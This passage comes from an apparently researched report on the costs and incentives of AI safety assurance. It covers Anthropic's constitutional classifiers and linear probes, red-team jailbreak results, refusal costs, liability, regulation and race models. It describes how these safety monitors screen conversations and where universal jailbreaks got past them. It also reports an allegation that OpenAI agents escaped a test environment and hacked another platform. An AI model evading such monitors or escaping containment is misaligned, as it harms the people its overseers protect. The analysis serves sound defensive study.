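*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses this whole family of defences theoretically, including for models whose inner workings are secret. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that process pictures and text, but protects only against changes to the picture. Existing text certificates can be weak. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a program that sorts news articles into four topics. Their full method certified 62% of the articles against three inserted tokens, and their lower-compute check certified 24%.

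The computation smoothing requires is a good explanation for why it has not been used for live video, where a delay of even one second would be too long. It is a weaker explanation for chatbots, because a company worried about weapons wants to know whether an answer is dangerous, and smoothing certifies only that the answer would stay the same if a few characters of the query changed. The versions that need much less computation date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies will adopt them.

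### Screening conversations about weapons

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two smaller language models screen each conversation. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off at any point.

Anthropic trains these classifiers using a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For example, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample conversations, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new samples.

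According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless queries and used so much computing that it might not have been practical to deploy. An improved version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts in a test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the share of real queries that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, had suggested that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

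### The arithmetic of a cascade

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. Attackers found it harder to get past, but it cost 50% more. To reduce the cost, they built a classifier cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per conversation, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, then

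average cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

The first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of conversations on to it. The average cost per conversation was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of using the second stage alone. The first stage accounted for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the total.

Conversations that the low-compute check doesn't flag never reach the better classifier, so Cunningham and colleagues made the check sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Many false alarms are acceptable, because a harmless conversation that the check flags only gets a second look.

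The cost of screening fell by a factor of 5.4 overall. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software together accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above imply.

Sending fewer conversations to the second stage would not have saved much more. Even if the first stage had sent none, the system would still have cost a third as much as the second stage alone. To get below that, Anthropic needed a much cheaper first stage.

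### Reusing the model's own calculations

As a language model writes, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers for each token. These activations normally serve only to produce the next token, but they also carry information about the subject of the conversation. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*,

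where *b* is a learned constant. A high score means that the conversation is probably harmful. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion learned numbers needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

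One unusual word can produce a high score by chance, so the developers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average and flags a conversation only if the average exceeds a threshold.

In a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations. With *c*₁ close to zero, the average compute was about 0.055 × *c*₂, an eighth of the previous 0.43. The reported saving was also about eightfold. The average depends heavily on the fraction passed on, as the comparison with smoothing shows. The first check for pictures also used almost no compute, but it sent about 40% of them to the compute-heavy stage.

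The probe reduced how often the second stage ran and also improved its results. For a flagged conversation, the system takes a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. On a collection of known attacks, the errors of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, probably because the probe reads activations and the classifiers read text. Averaging a probe with a classifier can therefore cancel out more errors than averaging two classifiers.

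Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which most outside companies that build products on Claude don't have. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each version. The cost of doing so is modest compared with running a large classifier on every conversation.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less computing, because the classifier would still use the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the earlier one, which would reduce the earlier system's 23.7% to about 0.8%, so the fall is not due only to comparing against a model that uses a lot of computing.

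### What the attackers found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to look for jailbreaks that would work on most questions about these weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing, compared with the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
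|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check of both together | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

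Anthropic's new system costs far less to run with no obvious loss of protection, but it is less clear that it is safer. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the new system and the two-stage cascade could easily be luck. The tests also used different questions, rewards and Claude models.

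Anthropic designed the system, organised the tests and published the results, so outside evidence matters. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, although participants in the programme had found none. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government testers examined several versions of the classifiers and found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment.

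Every system that the UK AI Security Institute tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, although they had become much slower to find, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Four months later, SecurityWeek reported a claim that someone had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic disputed the claim.

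These results suggest that classifiers make attacks slower and more expensive but not impossible. A certificate from randomized smoothing holds against every attack within its narrow limits, including attacks nobody has thought of. The evidence for Constitutional Classifiers covers a far more important danger, but a better attack can make it outdated.

### Requests refused by mistake

The computing cost of a safety check doesn't include the business lost when it refuses harmless requests. If a query costs one cent to answer, screening that adds 1% costs a hundredth of a cent per query. If the screening also wrongly refuses one query in 2,000, those refusals cost more than the added computing if each one loses the company more than 20 cents of business. Most paying customers would probably consider a failed hour of work a much larger loss.

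Nearly all refusals will be mistakes if dangerous requests are rare. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 50 refusals in every 100,000 queries. If only one of those 100,000 queries came from someone trying to make a weapon, and the system refused it, the other 49 refusals would be mistakes.

Refusals also fell by only about a third when all four systems were compared, from 0.073% with the earlier design to 0.050% with the new one. Anthropic's published drop of 87% instead compares the new system's rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In the later comparison, adding the probe raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%.

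A refusal rate averaged over all users doesn't show who gets refused. A biologist may trigger a weapons classifier every day, even though people asking for recipes almost never do. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because its tests had shown that the model could significantly help somebody developing a biological weapon. When the classifier flagged a request, a less capable Claude model answered it instead. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, but releasing without one put much of the burden on people with harmless questions about biology.

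Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users reported harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

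Anthropic bore some of the cost too. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs customers' queries to different AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one person's account, and nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales. But in September Anthropic presented fewer interventions as a selling point of its next model, which suggests it considered the loss significant.

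Anthropic has also set up a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Verification is a one-time cost for each customer, and it can spare a biologist who sends thousands of queries a year from repeated refusals.

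## Liability, regulation and competition: who pays for assurance

Anthropic pays to screen conversations about weapons, but most people harmed by a biological attack would not be its customers, and their losses would not appear in its accounts. Courts, regulators and better-informed buyers can give a company more reason to prevent such losses, while competition can weaken that incentive.

### Liability and its limits

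Liability turns external losses into private ones by making whoever caused an accident pay the victims. In the 1947 barge case, Learned Hand wrote the test for negligence as

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *L* the size of the injury and *P* its probability, or the reduction in probability if the precaution would not remove the risk entirely.

The delivery-robot company described earlier declined to spend $2 million a year on testing that would lower the probability of a $250 million accident from 3% to 1%. Under Hand's rule, this is negligent, so after an accident the company would owe its victims $190 million on top of its own loss of $60 million. This liability makes the testing worth buying.

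Hand had already decided, in a 1932 case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, that companies cannot excuse omitting a precaution by showing that their whole industry omits it. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a week of testing merely by showing that its rivals also test for a week.

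The economist Steven Shavell described the main weakness of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it treats any harm greater than its assets as if it were equal to them. Suppose the robot company is worth $90 million and must pay for every accident, whether or not it was careful. The testing then saves it 0.02 × $90 million, or $1.8 million a year, so it again declines to test.

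A negligence rule works somewhat better, because a careful company owes the victims nothing. With the testing, the robot company would spend $2 million a year and expect to lose another $0.6 million of its own. Without the testing, it would have a 3% chance each year of losing everything, an expected loss of $2.7 million, so it buys the testing. If the company were worth less than about $87 million, it would skip the testing.

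Insurance can restore the incentive to be careful if the law makes it compulsory and insurers charge careless companies more. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a financial guarantee against the damage they might leave behind. Small producers' environmental record improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. An insurer can inspect an oil well and compare it with thousands of others, but has no such record of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium.

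Liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers. W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave mock jurors cases about a carmaker that had left out a safety improvement. They tended to award higher punitive damages if the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the lives it would save. A company that expects this reaction has a reason not to do the calculation, or at least not to write it down.

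### Who would pay for an AI disaster in late 2026

In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost data, but businesses cannot claim for lost income, which could be the largest loss in a cyberattack. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

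American claims rest mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability law, and few have reached a verdict. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for that purpose. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so the case did not establish how much care such a company owes its users.

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the groups accuse the companies of knowingly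 building technology that poses catastrophic risks. They are seeking a court order rather than damages, so if they won, a judge could require precautions, but the companies would not have to compensate anyone.

Possible losses from AI far exceed the known insurance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of a $200 billion loss.

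Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A few specialist insurers sell separate AI cover. Some of them test the customer's system before setting a price, which makes them buyers of assurance. These policies are designed for mistakes such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, and a catastrophe would immediately exhaust their coverage.

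Shavell's problem is smaller for a company that investors value highly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In principle, it could pay for a disaster costing hundreds of billions. But most of that value is expected future profits, and a disaster would destroy many of them before victims reached court. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that a company pays while it still can. Judges would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

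### What buyers can see

Even without the threat of a lawsuit, a company may pay for assurance if customers will pay more for a safer product. Customers must then be able to tell which products are safer. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) examines markets where buyers can't judge quality. Its main example is used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers cannot see.

Suppose a thoroughly tested AI product costs $85 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an untested one costs $50 and is worth $60. If half the products are tested but buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $80. Suppliers of tested products then lose at least $5 on each sale and leave the market, even though every buyer would gladly pay $85 for a product they knew was tested. Once buyers realise only untested products remain, they pay no more than $60.

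A trustworthy certificate would solve this, but the company being certified usually chooses and pays the certifier. An evaluator who reports problems may lose the next contract. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The certifier's rules were lenient, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

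The best evidence on how to correct the conflict of interest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

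AI companies still mostly choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has gone further than most in granting access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They can check whether the company's safety practices work as described, which a tester who sees only the finished model can't do. Amodei had compared this arrangement to bank supervision, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Embedded evaluators have no such power, and Anthropic admits them voluntarily.

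Even giving customers perfect information has a limited effect on losses that fall on other people. A customer who learns that a model could help somebody attack a power grid may still buy it, because they would bear only a tiny part of the damage.

### Rules that bind every competitor

Suppose ten companies sell similar AI services at prices close to cost, and thorough testing would add 5% to that cost. If one company tests and raises its price, customers can move to the other nine. If the law requires all ten to test, no company loses customers to a rival that skips testing. Every price rises by about 5%, so customers pay for most of the assurance.

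A rule can also require too much or the wrong thing. Congress made positive train control compulsory for American railways, at a cost of about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. Laws that prescribe a particular method have a further disadvantage for AI, because a test may become uninformative within months. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems will apply in December 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI could release about 17 flagship models between those dates if it released one every 75 days, the interval between its two latest. The Act therefore states general requirements and leaves the methods to technical standards, but the duties were delayed mainly because those standards were late.

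The Act classifies AI as high-risk in uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated the costs using the example of a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

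| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---:|
| Quality of the training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. An outside certificate would add €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14%. When the Commission proposed the law, it expected lower costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for suppliers to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, together 5% to 9% of the development cost. The difference depends largely on how much of the work companies would do anyway. All these estimates predate ChatGPT and are of little use for estimating the cost of testing the most capable models.

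For a small company, the largest expense may be a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for design, testing and correcting faults. Renda and colleagues estimate that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. At the higher figure, the set-up cost per product is €330,000 for a company with one high-risk product and €3,300 for a company with a hundred. Requiring such a system can therefore drive out small suppliers even if their products are as safe as their competitors'.

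Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most capable AI models, places most of its duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the fine alone is unlikely to motivate a company of Anthropic's size to comply.

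The EU has postponed its high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. For most uses in the first group, the supplier will carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the conflict of interest remains. The delay does not cover general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them and test them against attacks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one.

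### Auditors by 31 December

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

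The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though no date is set for the auditors to finish. By the same day, each company is also to announce a timetable for technical controls and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

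Money should not be much of an obstacle. If continuous oversight cost each of the six companies $5 million a year, in line with the rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues, together they would pay $30 million a year, less than 0.05% of what Anthropic raised from its share sale. What the auditors may see, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish their findings matter more. An auditor whom the company selects and pays is in the same position as the ordinary auditors in Gujarat.

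The accord gives all six companies the same deadlines, so none falls behind by keeping to them. But because the accord is voluntary, a company under pressure can do the minimum. The accord also does not bind developers in other countries.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, is vaguer about outside testing. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits all signatories to strict safety standards with independent evaluation. But developers specifically promise only to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders run a few tests could say it complies. The declaration's plan to publish results in a standard format and a shared repository is more useful, since buyers could compare models and testers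 could avoid repeating each other's work.

Government.nl lists nine governments, including those of Britain and Japan, and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. She notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

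### A model of a race

A safety tax is the money, speed or capability a developer gives up to make its system safer. Leike's alignment taxes are examples. A company that gives up more than its rivals may fall behind them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the consequences mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety offsets one unit of capability. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

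If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one does best by choosing

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

More rivals and more enmity therefore reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race more than cutting corners does. If every capability is public, the result depends on the leader's advantage Δ over the second team:

*s* = Δ / *e*, again with a maximum of 1.

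The leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it were any more cautious, the second team would prefer to take more risk to overtake it. The table gives the average probability of a disaster for μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | All capabilities are public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

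In the model, public knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead cannot be careful without risking its lead. This finding is awkward for advocates of openness, but it concerns information about capability and does not extend to publishing the results of safety tests.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner who takes everything, while real AI companies sell competing products for years. It also assumes that safety brings no commercial advantage. Amodei thinks it does, and calls the effect a "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If safety attracts enough staff and customers, the safety tax shrinks or even becomes a benefit.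 Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies away from safety. When OpenAI cut its testing time in 2025, people who knew about the tests blamed the rush to release.

### Anthropic's pledges and its six-week delay

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them, even if this meant stopping alone. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic later argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes) but would not create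 the wider deliberation that is missing.

The race model partly supports this argument. With two teams, maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team unilaterally commits to full safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the probability of a disaster also falls, from 50% to 44%. If the rival learns of the commitment, it has less to fear and can be more careful too, which lowers the probability of a disaster to about 12%. With five teams, however, the other four still compete with each other, and one team's commitment lowers the probability only from 80% to about 75%. Anthropic has several close competitors, so its position is closer to the five-team case.

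On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons, which are to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment. He says that no incident prompted the decision, and he calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

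This is roughly what the race model predicts for a leader, which can give up part of its lead for safety. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead. The delay also fits the February policy, which made a delay depend on being ahead. But a single decision is weak evidence for a model, and Anthropic may have had other motives, since it had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, amid strong criticism of its safety record.

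Some of that criticism came in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised and published on 18 November. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and the signatories include both campaigners for a pause and people who want faster development. The February change did weaken the pledges, although Anthropic publicly gave its reasons for it. The statement does not address whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals.

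Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the technology will do great good. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the dangers of commercial competition, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to profit from it. He doubts that any AI company can judge when to slow down independently of its own stake in the decision.

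Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that the delay is too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate does not count what Anthropic may gain from better security in the meantime. Lifland considers another Anthropic measure more important, an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new model to develop more capable ones. He expects this wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

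Amodei now wants a law that would impose such a wait on every leading company, initially for 60 to 90 days, and require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for the companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory and for outside auditors to enforce them. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help pace development internationally.

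The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that this is an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Both readings may be partly right. A company that would like to be more careful but fears its rivals should want a rule that binds them all, and so should a leader that can pay for compliance more easily than a newcomer. Details of a law, such as whether it exempts small developers and whether it lets companies pick their own auditors, would help to distinguish these motives. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China.

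## How growth in deployment changes each kind of cost

The bill for assurance also depends on how widely people use a product. Over a given period it comes to

total cost = *F* + *v* × *V* + *u* × *N* + *q* × *Q*.

Here *F* is the one-off cost, *v* the cost of assuring one version, *V* the number of versions, *u* the cost per unit, *N* the number of units, *q* the cost per use and *Q* the number of uses. Dividing by the number of units gives

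cost per unit = *F* / *N* + *v* × *V* / *N* + *u* + *q* × *Q* / *N*.

As a company sells more units, each unit's share of the one-off and per-version costs shrinks towards zero. The per-unit cost stays the same, and so does each unit's total per-use cost, as long as each unit gets the same amount of use.

### One product at two sizes

Suppose a company's household robots run on an AI model. All figures in this example are assumptions, not estimates. A formal proof of the robot's control software costs $10 million. A thorough test of the model costs $1 million, and the company releases ten versions in a year. Each robot has a $200 sensor and uses $1,000 of computing that year. A safety check on every query adds 23% to the computing bill, or 1% if engineers redesign the check, roughly as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

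The company sells one configuration at 1,000 robots and 100 configurations at 10 million, because hospitals, warehouses and families want different tools and instructions. Each configuration needs its own test.

| Method | Total, 1,000 robots | Per robot | Total, 10 million robots | Per robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proof | $10 million | $10,000 | $10 million | $1 |
| Tests of ten versions | $10 million | $10,000 | $1 billion | $100 |
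| Sensor | $200,000 | $200 | $2 billion | $200 |
| Check that adds 23% | $230,000 | $230 | $2.3 billion | $230 |
| Check that adds 1% | $10,000 | $10 | $100 million | $10 |

With the 23% check, the proof and the tests make up 98% of the small company's bill. The proof is 0.2% of the large company's bill, and the sensor and the check make up 81%.

When the bill is large, it is also worth paying engineers to reduce it. Replacing the 23% check with the 1% check saves $220 per robot a year. If the redesign cost $20 million, it would pay for itself within a year for any company with more than about 91,000 robots. A growing company can therefore pay a one-off cost to lower its per-use cost, which a small company cannot afford to do.

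### New versions and different configurations

A one-off cost recurs when the product changes. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would release about 11 in a year and OpenAI about 8, so ten versions is a realistic assumption. The average gap between the two companies' releases fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026.

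Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from the cloud company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. If a model's traffic halves at that rate, about 0.25% of it remains after a year, so year-old test results are for a model that hardly anyone still uses.

If programmers have to redo a share *r* of a proof for each new version, the proof's cost rises from *F* to *F* × (1 + *r* × *V*) after *V* new versions. Redoing the seL4 kernel's proof after one troublesome change took 17% of the original effort. If each new version required the same share, ten versions would raise the cost of the robot proof from $10 million to $27 million. That is still only $2.70 per robot for the large company, but $27,000 per robot for the small one.

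Variety is a bigger problem for the large company, because new customers tend to bring new configurations. Suppose the company adds one configuration for every 100,000 robots it sells. Testing then becomes a per-unit cost of $100 (10 × $1 million / 100,000), however many robots the company sells.

AI models already exist in many configurations. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four small open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Testing each derivative at $1 million would cost $2.7 billion in total, though many probably have few users. Testing only the four originals would not be enough. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), further training can make a model less robust and undo part of its alignment, and many attacks succeed more often in some subjects than in others.

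Testers can save money by comparing each derivative with the original and testing only what changed. If 90% of the robot test carried over, each release would cost $0.9 million for the shared part and 100 × $0.1 million for the rest. Ten releases would cost $109 million instead of $1 billion. But the testers would have to know which results carry over, and further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

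### Whether volume lowers the price

The $200 sensor may become cheaper as its makers produce more of them. For many products, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as the experience curve:

*c* = *c*₁ × *X*^(−*b*),

where *X* is the number of items made so far, *c*₁ is the cost of the first one and *b* measures how quickly costs fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated *b* for 51 products. The last column applies three of their results to the robot's sensor.

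| Product | *b* | Fall in cost per doubling | A $200 sensor after a tenfold rise in cumulative production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.68 | 38% | $42 |
| Solar panels | 0.38 | 23% | $83 |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | $170 |

Lafond and colleagues tested how well the curve predicts costs by fitting it to a few years of past data and comparing its forecasts with actual costs in the years that followed. For these forecasts they used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, the forecasts were only slightly better than those from assuming that costs fall by the same percentage every year.

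The two methods give similar results because production of most of these goods grew at a steady rate, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of time. Falling prices may also cause production to grow, because they increase sales. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves and left out products that had not clearly improved, so the sample probably makes falling costs look more common than they are. Lidar became far cheaper as production grew, but some other sensors may not.

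### Failures that happen together

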